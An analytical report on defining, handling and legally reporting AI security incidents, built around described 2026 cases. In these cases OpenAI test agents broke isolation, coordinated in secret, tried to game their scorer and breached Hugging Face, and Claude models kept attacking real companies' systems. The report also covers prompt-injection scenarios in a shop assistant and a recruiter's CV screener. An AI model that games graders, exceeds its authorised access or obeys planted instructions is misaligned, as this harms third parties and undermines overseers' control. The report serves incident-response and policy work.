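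The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work for customers and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, so some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found a way to leave each other messages and used a flaw in supporting software to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were from the unsolved group.

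METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

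The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It had an AI system analyse 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The system classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a pass they hadn't earned, and they entered Hugging Face because it might hold useful information.

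They didn't need that information. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to generate the answers the test expected. But they had inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so according to METR they could have passed by just submitting them.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided not to take part. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to.

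### The Anthropic and UK test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they hadn't broken out of their test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, had left it connected to the internet, although the instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

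In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped attacking a different company once it concluded that its target was real.

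Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to do what their developers intend. That is a fair description of the run that stopped, but it is less convincing for the four that continued, because the false instruction explains how the attack began but not why it continued.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this incident differed from others because the model had internet access by design. No barrier had failed and nobody had misconfigured the connection, so the actions could only have been unauthorised because they exceeded a limit on what the model was allowed to do online.

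All these models were being tested for hacking ability without their usual safeguards, so the cases provide little evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures show the risk is real but don't establish an industry pattern.

### The organisation entered

Hugging Face had an incident under all three definitions. Its code and credentials did not stay confidential, which meets the access definition. The agents used other people's credentials and ran unauthorised code, which meets the execution definition. Supporters of the influence definition also count a break-in as an incident.

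Whether an event is a security incident doesn't depend on what the intruder wanted. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the agents had still copied the private code, and Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials.

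It is less clear that Hugging Face had an *AI* security incident. CISA's definition covers AI systems and other systems that an AI system has created or enabled, but the agents entered through ordinary servers that process datasets. Hugging Face could reasonably record the event as a conventional break-in carried out by AI agents. So could the companies that Claude entered, one of which had a familiar weakness, a web page that exposed credentials.

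### The developer

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. On 26 June they gained administrator control of the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and on 4 July their activity made that service unavailable. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a wider part of the research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

Under the US statutory wording, this was an incident on OpenAI's own systems, because an occurrence had jeopardised their integrity and availability without lawful authority. The wording doesn't require an outside attacker, or even a human one. OpenAI can't rely on the exception for authorised testing, because it had authorised the agents to attack the targets in their tasks, but not the service they got their software from. Its responders opened a security incident on 5 July.

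As far as either investigation shows, nobody had stolen the model itself, tampered with it or planted instructions for it. On that evidence, its confidentiality, integrity and availability had not failed, unless integrity includes behaving as the developer intended. Under that definition, every serious malfunction is a loss of integrity.

The execution definition doesn't require an outside attacker, because it counts any prohibited action, whatever caused it. By this definition, both OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look, but they couldn't authorise it to enter someone else's database, because a company can authorise access only to systems it controls.

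Under the influence definition, the Anthropic cases don't qualify, because the false statement that misled Claude came from Anthropic, which was entitled to instruct the model. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because the agents steered each other. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Messages from other agents had no authority under the usual ranking of sources, so an agent that followed one was arguably under unauthorised influence. But this doesn't cover the agents that first looked for a way to cheat, since they had read only their own tasks. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also require a threat model that includes an attacker. Without one, they would call the result a non-security model failure.

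| Case | Organisation entered | Developer, access definition | Developer, execution definition | Developer, influence definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Incident | Incident on OpenAI's infrastructure, but not in the model | Incident | Doubtful, because agents steered each other but no outsider steered them |
| Anthropic's test runs | Incident at all three organisations | No incident, because the tests ran apart from Anthropic's sensitive systems | Incident | No incident, because the misleading statement was Anthropic's own |
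| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Incident, if the model entered anyone's system | No known incident | Incident, if the model exceeded the testers' limits | No known incident |

In the UK case, the institute ran the tests and Anthropic built the model. Under the execution definition, the incident would most naturally belong to the institute, which decided what the agent was allowed to do. Anthropic would still want to know about it, because other customers' agents run on the same model.

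### A separate category for incidents the AI causes

In NIST's workshop slides, Raunak and Cihon suggest one way to handle the developer's side. Alongside the category for attacks on AI, they propose "AI-induced incidents", in which the AI system does the harm. The working definition covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm.

Some of their examples involve misuse, such as a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Others are malfunctions, including hallucinations, failures in critical infrastructure and reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. OpenAI describes what its agents were doing at Hugging Face as reward hacking, so that case seems to belong with the malfunctions.

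The slides limit the category to harm "aside from compromise of security properties", but the harm to Hugging Face was such a compromise. Raunak and Cihon probably mean the security properties of the AI system that caused the harm, since a state's hacking operation would also compromise somebody's systems. Formal guidance would need to make this explicit. Raunak and Cihon also suggest that NIST might restrict the category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which could exclude the theft of a company's private code.

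In October 2026, NIST and other agencies defined an "SI control incident" by uninstructed actions instead of a list of harms, which avoids the second difficulty. OpenAI's agents fit this definition well. Claude is harder to classify, because Anthropic had told it to break into a system and it broke into the wrong one.

Pustozerova and colleagues also separate security incidents from incidents caused by the AI. Their proposals for reporting agent incidents focus on the first kind, and they exclude the second, naming the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. They explain that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed. Such a report needs details about the attacker. But they say their way of describing an agent could also be useful for the excluded cases.

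This separation makes sense because a researcher studying how criminals attack agents will learn little from a collection that mixes criminals' methods with the mistakes of models nobody attacked. The two kinds of event also call for different specialists. A security team can find and revoke a stolen password, but it may not know why training taught a model to cheat. Investigators looking only for an intruder would have missed OpenAI's finding that some of its training runs had rewarded the model for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour increased during training.

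### AI agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models as they treat employees with access to secrets. The memorandum is about US government agencies, contractors and other high-stakes settings.

Security services have long accepted that an incident doesn't need an outsider. The US government's National Insider Threat Task Force defines the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this to two elements, authorised access and an action that can do damage, regardless of intent. One of their human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco. He withheld administrative control over parts of the city's network, which he could do without breaking in because he already ran it.

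An AI model can meet both conditions. Agencies now give models access to classified networks, and in laboratory tests models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't show what a model will do in real use. Their main complaint is that most existing programmes define an insider as "a person" or as personnel, so a model that leaks a secret may fall outside the rules that would apply to an employee who did the same.

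This argument closely fits part of the July case. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential so that they could install software packages. The agents used it, without exploiting any flaw, to build a message board that OpenAI had not approved. If a human employee misused a company system this way, or went on to seize administrator rights, the security team would handle it.

The insider comparison helps less with harm to outsiders. Insider programmes protect the organisation or country that granted the access, but the agents were intruders to Hugging Face, and the harm in Anthropic's case also fell on outsiders. The memorandum is about which risks to watch for and doesn't say when a risk becomes an incident.

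If intent is ignored, a mistake counts as an incident only when it puts confidentiality, integrity or availability at risk, as under the access definition. Pistillo and colleagues count accidental disclosures by a model, which they call "spills", as insider risk. Organisations already treat people this way. An employee who emails a confidential file to the wrong address has caused a security incident, though she meant no harm and nobody tricked her. The recruiter's assistant has only done its job badly if it misjudges a CV on its own, but if it emails the applicants' files to a stranger, their confidentiality is lost whatever the reason.

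Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, because agents that run on the same model are likely to share its habits. One employee's disloyalty is little evidence about her colleagues. METR followed 533 agents that were active on the message board before and during the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Suspending one account would have achieved little, and OpenAI eventually stopped all use of the research model that most of these agents ran on.

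### When nobody knows the cause yet

It is easiest to separate attacks from malfunctions after an investigation. In the first hours, the recruiter's firm may know only that its assistant has sent the applicants' files to an unknown address. The AI was the object of an attack if a hidden line in a CV made it send the files, but the cause of the harm if it confused two email addresses.

Hugging Face was in this position for days. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had already contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. If its procedures had required it to decide first whether a criminal or a malfunctioning test was to blame, it couldn't have done so, because the evidence about the agents' reasoning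 was at OpenAI.

OpenAI didn't make the connection at first either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. If each had filed a report under a separate scheme on 19 July, Hugging Face would probably have recorded an attack and OpenAI a test that went wrong, and anyone reading only one scheme's reports would have missed the other half of the case.

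Establishing agents' motives is slow, even with access to their reasoning. METR spent six days and roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on the question and still couldn't cleanly separate the agents' aims. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the definition of an incident depends on intent, an organisation may therefore have to act long before it can tell whether one has occurred.

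Knowing that no outsider is involved can also give false reassurance. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but the activity may have seemed less dangerous because it came from the company's own test rather than an intruder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

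Calling the event a security incident didn't prevent a recurrence either. After the outage in early July, the responders removed the shared credential, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the package service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. The repair addressed the flaw the agents had used but not their tendency to look for one. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

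OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is writing a response protocol triggered by what an agent does, such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with other agents without authorisation. Under its new monitoring rules, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, even if they don't know whether someone hijacked the agent.

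The same order would work for other organisations. A firm can declare a security incident when an agent exceeds its authority or puts protected information at risk, and decide later whether the cause was an attacker or a malfunction. The firm would then use NIST's two categories to classify what an investigation finds, rather than to decide whom to call at the start. There would be some false alarms, and security staff would sometimes respond to a problem that only the model's developers can fix. But the recruiter's firm would lose more by waiting, because the assistant may still be sending files while two teams decide which of them is responsible.

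## What each definition makes reportable

The recruiter's firm can choose when to start an emergency response, but the law sets when it must notify an authority. Few reporting laws have a trigger that exactly matches any of the three definitions, and several are triggered by harm rather than by a security failure. The same events can therefore lead to no reports under one law and thousands under another.

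### One month at an invented company

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. In one month it receives 10,000 planted instructions, and 100 of them each change an answer it gives. In 10 of those cases, the assistant also makes a tool call the shop never authorised. Eight of the calls issue refunds the shop didn't owe, and the other two send customers' data to a stranger. Nobody is injured, and none of the other harms on a typical legal list occurs.

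If the law required a separate report for each incident, the shop would owe the following.

| Rule | Reports due | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm trigger | 0 | Only a harm on the list |
| Access definition, narrow reading of integrity | 2 | The leaks |
| Execution definition | 10 | The unauthorised refunds and the leaks |
| Influence definition | 100 | Every changed answer |
| Any of the three definitions, with attempts included | 10,000 | Every planted instruction |

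On the narrow reading, the access definition leaves out the refunds because the shop's records show them accurately. On the broader reading, in which integrity covers the assistant's behaviour, it gives 100 reports, the same number as the influence definition. The influence definition gives fewer than 100 if an answer must also violate one of the shop's objectives, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues require.

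If attempts are included, each definition counts the same 10,000 instructions, which is 100 times the earlier total under the influence definition and 5,000 times the earlier total under the narrow access definition. At half an hour per report, the shop needs 5,000 hours to write them all, or about 31 people working full time for the month, and the authority receives 5,000 reports for every leak.

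The total also depends on what the law treats as one incident. The ISO/IEC standard lets a single incident include several related events. If each of the 100 successful instructions used one of four wordings, the shop could reasonably file four reports under the influence definition.

These counts assume that the shop notices everything. It would probably find the leaks and refunds in its ordinary logs, but might never learn about most of the 90 cases in which only an answer changed. Reporting periods usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so discovering one late doesn't by itself violate the rules. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) describes a company discovering that someone has been exploiting a prompt injection against its assistant for three weeks. Under most of the rules below, that company would still have its full reporting period left.

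### From the OECD's definition to the EU's harm trigger

The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many lawmakers borrow, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property or the environment. The definition covers such events whether or not an attacker was involved.

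The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to reporting. Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
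- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's list is narrower than the OECD's, which does not require injury or damage to be serious and also mentions labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities. Seriousness is hard to judge consistently, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) calls this one of the main problems with the Act's reporting rules. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

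A compromise alone doesn't have to be reported. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the reporting duty covers the agent vulnerabilities they list, including EchoLeak, only if they cause a listed harm. A malfunction that seriously injures someone is reportable even if nobody attacked the system.

The fundamental-rights result is the hardest to apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so a lawyer could argue that the shop's two leaks infringed an obligation to protect fundamental rights. The count of zero is correct only if they did not. A similar argument could apply to the CV with the hidden line if the resulting choice of candidate breaches discrimination law.

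The provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must report incidents. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, so the recruiter's assistant could qualify, but the shop's probably would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the company using the system becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

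### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (EUR-Lex).

Sources differ on whether the Omnibus delayed incident reporting. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the Omnibus was finally adopted, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties. Pustozerova and colleagues write that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026.

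The text supports Pustozerova and colleagues on the formal date. The amended provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpone only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly. On this reading, the reporting duty formally applies in December 2026, but it is hard to identify a provider it binds.

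Even the Commission's guidance on the duty is late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only opened a consultation on a draft that September. The final version had still not appeared by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Most will go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, such as a recruitment assistant, the report will usually go to the Commission's AI Office.

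### The EU rules that already apply

The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act classes these models as carrying systemic risk, meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission gained enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, and most of them have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

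Commitment 9 of the Code sets out how a signatory should meet the duty. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on incident reporting. A first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), are a separate category with a five-day deadline. The Code therefore treats some compromises as serious without requiring an injury, which brings it closer to the access definition than Article 73 is.

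A company that only uses a model is more likely to report under older laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers security breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The company responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This duty applies regardless of what made the shop's assistant send the data.

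NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An organisation must report an incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

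NIS2 can partly replace the AI Act's reporting duty. Under Article 73, a provider with an equivalent duty under another EU law reports only infringements of fundamental rights through the AI Act, at least for uses such as critical infrastructure. But a leak of personal data can require notifying the data protection authority under the GDPR, in addition to any report under the AI Act. Banks and insurers also have to consider the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Meghnagi and colleagues advise companies to spend part of their first 30 days of incident preparation working out which of these laws cover each of their AI systems.

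### The US rules

U.S. law imposes no general duty to report AI security incidents. A company may have to report one under a cybersecurity law, a securities rule or a state law on advanced models, each with its own trigger.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require firms in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and then set a target of May 2026.

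The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) 2023 rule protects investors rather than users. A listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Like CISA's definition of an incident, the SEC's covers unauthorised occurrences that jeopardise any of the three security properties, but almost nothing in the shop's month would be material. Two leaked customer records are unlikely to matter to investors, but a manipulated assistant that lost the company a large contract might.

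California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills more than 50 people;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
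- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. A theft of model weights that injures no one doesn't fall under the state's category for stolen weights, but it would probably require a report within five days under the EU's Code.

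New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A listed harm linked to a high-risk AI system | The system's provider | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
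| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless risk to people is unlikely | The organisation responsible for the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
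| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident with a significant impact | Organisations in the listed sectors | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning; 72 for a notification; a month for a final report |
| CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident | Covered firms in critical sectors | CISA | 72 hours, once a final rule takes effect |
| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Listed companies | The public, through an SEC filing | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
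| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

If the shop operates in the EU, it will probably send the data protection authority two notifications, or one if it treats the leaks as a single breach. No rule in the table requires it to report the eight refunds or the other 90 changed answers unless they have some further effect. The actual total would match the count under the narrow access definition, mainly because the assistant leaked personal data. If the assistant had leaked the shop's pricing strategy instead, the total would probably be zero.

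### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several wider reporting triggers in bills and committee drafts. The descriptions below follow the texts of May and June 2026, which are not law and which Congress can still rewrite.

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), a U.S. House bill, covers flaws rather than incidents. In the substitute text that Representative Deborah Ross offered in June, a flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. It is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm". NIST would run a voluntary reporting programme, including a national database.

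Under this definition, if a single weakness let all 100 planted instructions succeed, the shop would have one flaw to report, and it could report it before anyone used it. Because the definition includes the words "implicit policy", a company could report a flaw even if it had never written down that customers' emails must not direct the assistant, though people might then argue about what the policy was.

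The bill does not define an incident. Instead, NIST would bring together companies, researchers and agencies to agree on definitions, distinguish AI security incidents from safety incidents, and assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would have to report to Congress within three years of enactment. The Warner bills also propose a voluntary database, but they define an incident in their text.

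H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make reporting compulsory for a small group. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill tells the Secretary of Commerce to designate models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report several kinds of activity, including:

- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
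- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success;
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking.

No harm has to occur for a report to be due. A model's capabilities could require one even if nobody has attacked the model and it hasn't misbehaved. The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, if the model isn't in use and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act the same way in use. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not an escape.

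The bill also requires a developer to report a near miss, but only if the event would have posed a serious risk and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" and other controls of the developer. An attack that fails because the attacker mistyped an address could therefore count as a near miss, but an attack that a filter stops does not. This rule is useful because it avoids reports on thousands of harmless attempts. The shop wouldn't have to report anything in any case, because it doesn't develop a designated model.

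A House subcommittee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, H.R. 8800, includes an AI incident reporting programme for the Defense Department. Brown (2026) summarises the proposal for the law firm Wiley in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*. Covered incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. The guardrail criterion resembles the execution definition, but it can also cover an answer if the guardrails limit what the system may say or recommend. Brown notes that the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report.

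S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is clearer about this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went to the Committee on Armed Services on 2 June. It would give contractors that supply the department with designated frontier models 72 hours to report theft of model weights, a compromised supply chain, or the manipulation of certain components. These components include training data, system prompts, safety filters and retrieval corpora (the document collections a system searches for information). Contractors would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or previously undisclosed behaviour that poses a significant risk.

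Some of these triggers apply even if an attempt fails and causes no harm. The bill covers attempts by a foreign adversary to "influence" sensitive information or systems related to an AI model. If the shop were a defence contractor and a foreign intelligence service had planted the 10,000 instructions, each instruction might be reportable. The department could limit this in the guidance the bill requires on how to decide whether an incident is material or reportable.

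### Under-reporting, overload and secrets

A narrow reporting trigger can leave attacks unreported until someone is seriously harmed. None of the shop's events would appear in a system that used the AI Act's list of harms, even though the same planted text might work against a hospital's assistant. Pustozerova and colleagues note that near misses can be a valuable source of learning, but they also warn that the administrative burden of reporting can itself cause failures. For example, a security team that has to write 10,000 reports has less time to prevent leaks.

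Companies may also withhold reports to protect their secrets. A useful report on an agent can reveal its system prompt, tools, data sources and weaknesses. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to a gap in verification. The comparison is imperfect because the convention binds states, but AI companies have a similar reason to fear that competitors will see their reports.

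An attacker could even cause an incident to force a disclosure. The authority could guard against this by publishing only totals, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that carefully crafted reports can defeat that protection too. Suppose an authority announces six incidents involving refund assistants, and a competitor filed five of them itself under different names. It can then work out that its only rival filed the sixth.

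They recommend separating the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, and adjusting the detail to the audience. A public report could use standard categories instead of a written account, while a court or an investigator trying to reproduce the attack could see more. The categories have to be broad enough that each contains several reports, or a rare combination of categories will identify the company. But a public entry marked "prompt injection" gives other companies very little help in protecting themselves.

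Aviation offers a more encouraging comparison. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires reporting of the more serious safety events and provides a voluntary scheme for others. Authorities must remove identifying details, and a principle called just culture protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those who were grossly negligent or deliberately broke the rules. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that reporting can be mandatory without being punitive for the reporter, and suggest a similar approach for the AI Act.

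The main difficulty with applying just culture to AI is that the reporter is a company. Just culture mainly protects individuals, such as pilots and engineers, from blame by their employers and regulators. Under the AI Act, the provider reports to an authority that can restrict or withdraw its product. A company with that much at stake may need stronger reassurance than a pilot does, but protecting it completely would weaken the regulator.

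Of the two House proposals, H.R. 9477 would give developers who report much more protection. It would keep reports out of court cases against the developer and prevent governments from using them to regulate it or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently, and a developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues. The defence draft provides only that a report made in good faith will not "on the basis of that report alone" lead to adverse contract action. Brown observes that this may protect contractors less than they hope.

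Dividing reports into compulsory and voluntary ones, as aviation does, would also reduce the overload. The shop could report each of the 10 unauthorised tool calls individually, plus any changed answer with serious consequences, and send the authority a monthly count of failed attempts. The shop would then write about 10 reports instead of 10,000, and the authority would still see a sudden rise in attacks.

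### Which rules cover a changed answer

The harm triggers in the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover a changed answer unless something much worse follows, so the approved CV wouldn't ordinarily meet any of them. The GDPR might cover it if the assistant saves the false approval to the candidate's record, because that could be an unlawful alteration of personal data. This argument is much weaker if the recruiter only reads the recommendation on a screen.

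Of the rules already in force, NIS2 is the most likely to cover a changed answer with serious consequences. Suppose an electricity company's security assistant reads a planted web page and plays down a serious alert. If integrity includes the assistant's behaviour, the planted text has compromised a service. The company must then report the incident if the missed alert could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder never gets in. NIS2 wouldn't cover the approved CV, because a wasted interview isn't a significant impact. The SEC's rule could also cover a changed answer, but only if the consequences were material to investors.

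The proposed bills would cover more. H.R. 9333 would allow the recruiter to report the weakness behind the approved CV, but wouldn't require it. H.R. 9477 is a poor fit because it is about models that try to escape control, and a model that follows a stranger's instruction isn't obviously trying to do that. S. 4656 would cover text planted in a collection of documents that a military AI assistant searches, even if the text didn't change an answer. It is less clear whether a page on the open web belongs to such a collection.

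The House defence draft covers a changed answer most directly, because it requires no breach, attacker or actual harm. If the approved guardrails prohibit a military assistant from letting outside text determine a recommendation, a recommendation that breaks this rule is a covered incident. Without such a guardrail, someone would have to show that the answer could foreseeably cause harm or that the system's performance had materially degraded.

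## How each definition changes investigation and repair

Suppose the recruiter's assistant now has a memory and a searchable archive of every CV the firm has received. One Monday it opens a CV with a hidden paragraph containing instructions to email the other applicants' files to an outside address and to save a note that candidates from a certain agency have already passed screening. The assistant does both. On Thursday an applicant complains that a stranger has her address and work history.

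The firm has to detect the incident, contain it, remove the cause, restore the assistant and decide when to close the case. What it does at each stage depends on what it thinks went wrong.

### Repairing access

Under the access definition, the team first checks what left the firm. The mail log shows a message with 40 files attached, sent from the recruiter's account to an address nobody recognises. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly begins its method for investigating generative AI applications by establishing what access the organisation intended to allow.

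The team suspends the account, blocks the outside address and changes the credentials. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to replace any keys the AI integration could have reached and to choose reversible containment steps. The team then looks for the entry point, but finds no stolen password or strange sign-in. If it stops there, it may blame the recruiter. If it follows the Centre's advice to check which prompts, documents and tools were involved, it can find the CV and add checks to the application portal. The team restores the account and closes the case once files stop leaving.

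Changing the credentials is a sensible precaution, since the assistant may have exposed some of them. But the candidate never had the recruiter's password, so changing it doesn't keep her out. The assistant can still email any file to anyone, and the note about the agency is still in its memory.

### Repairing execution

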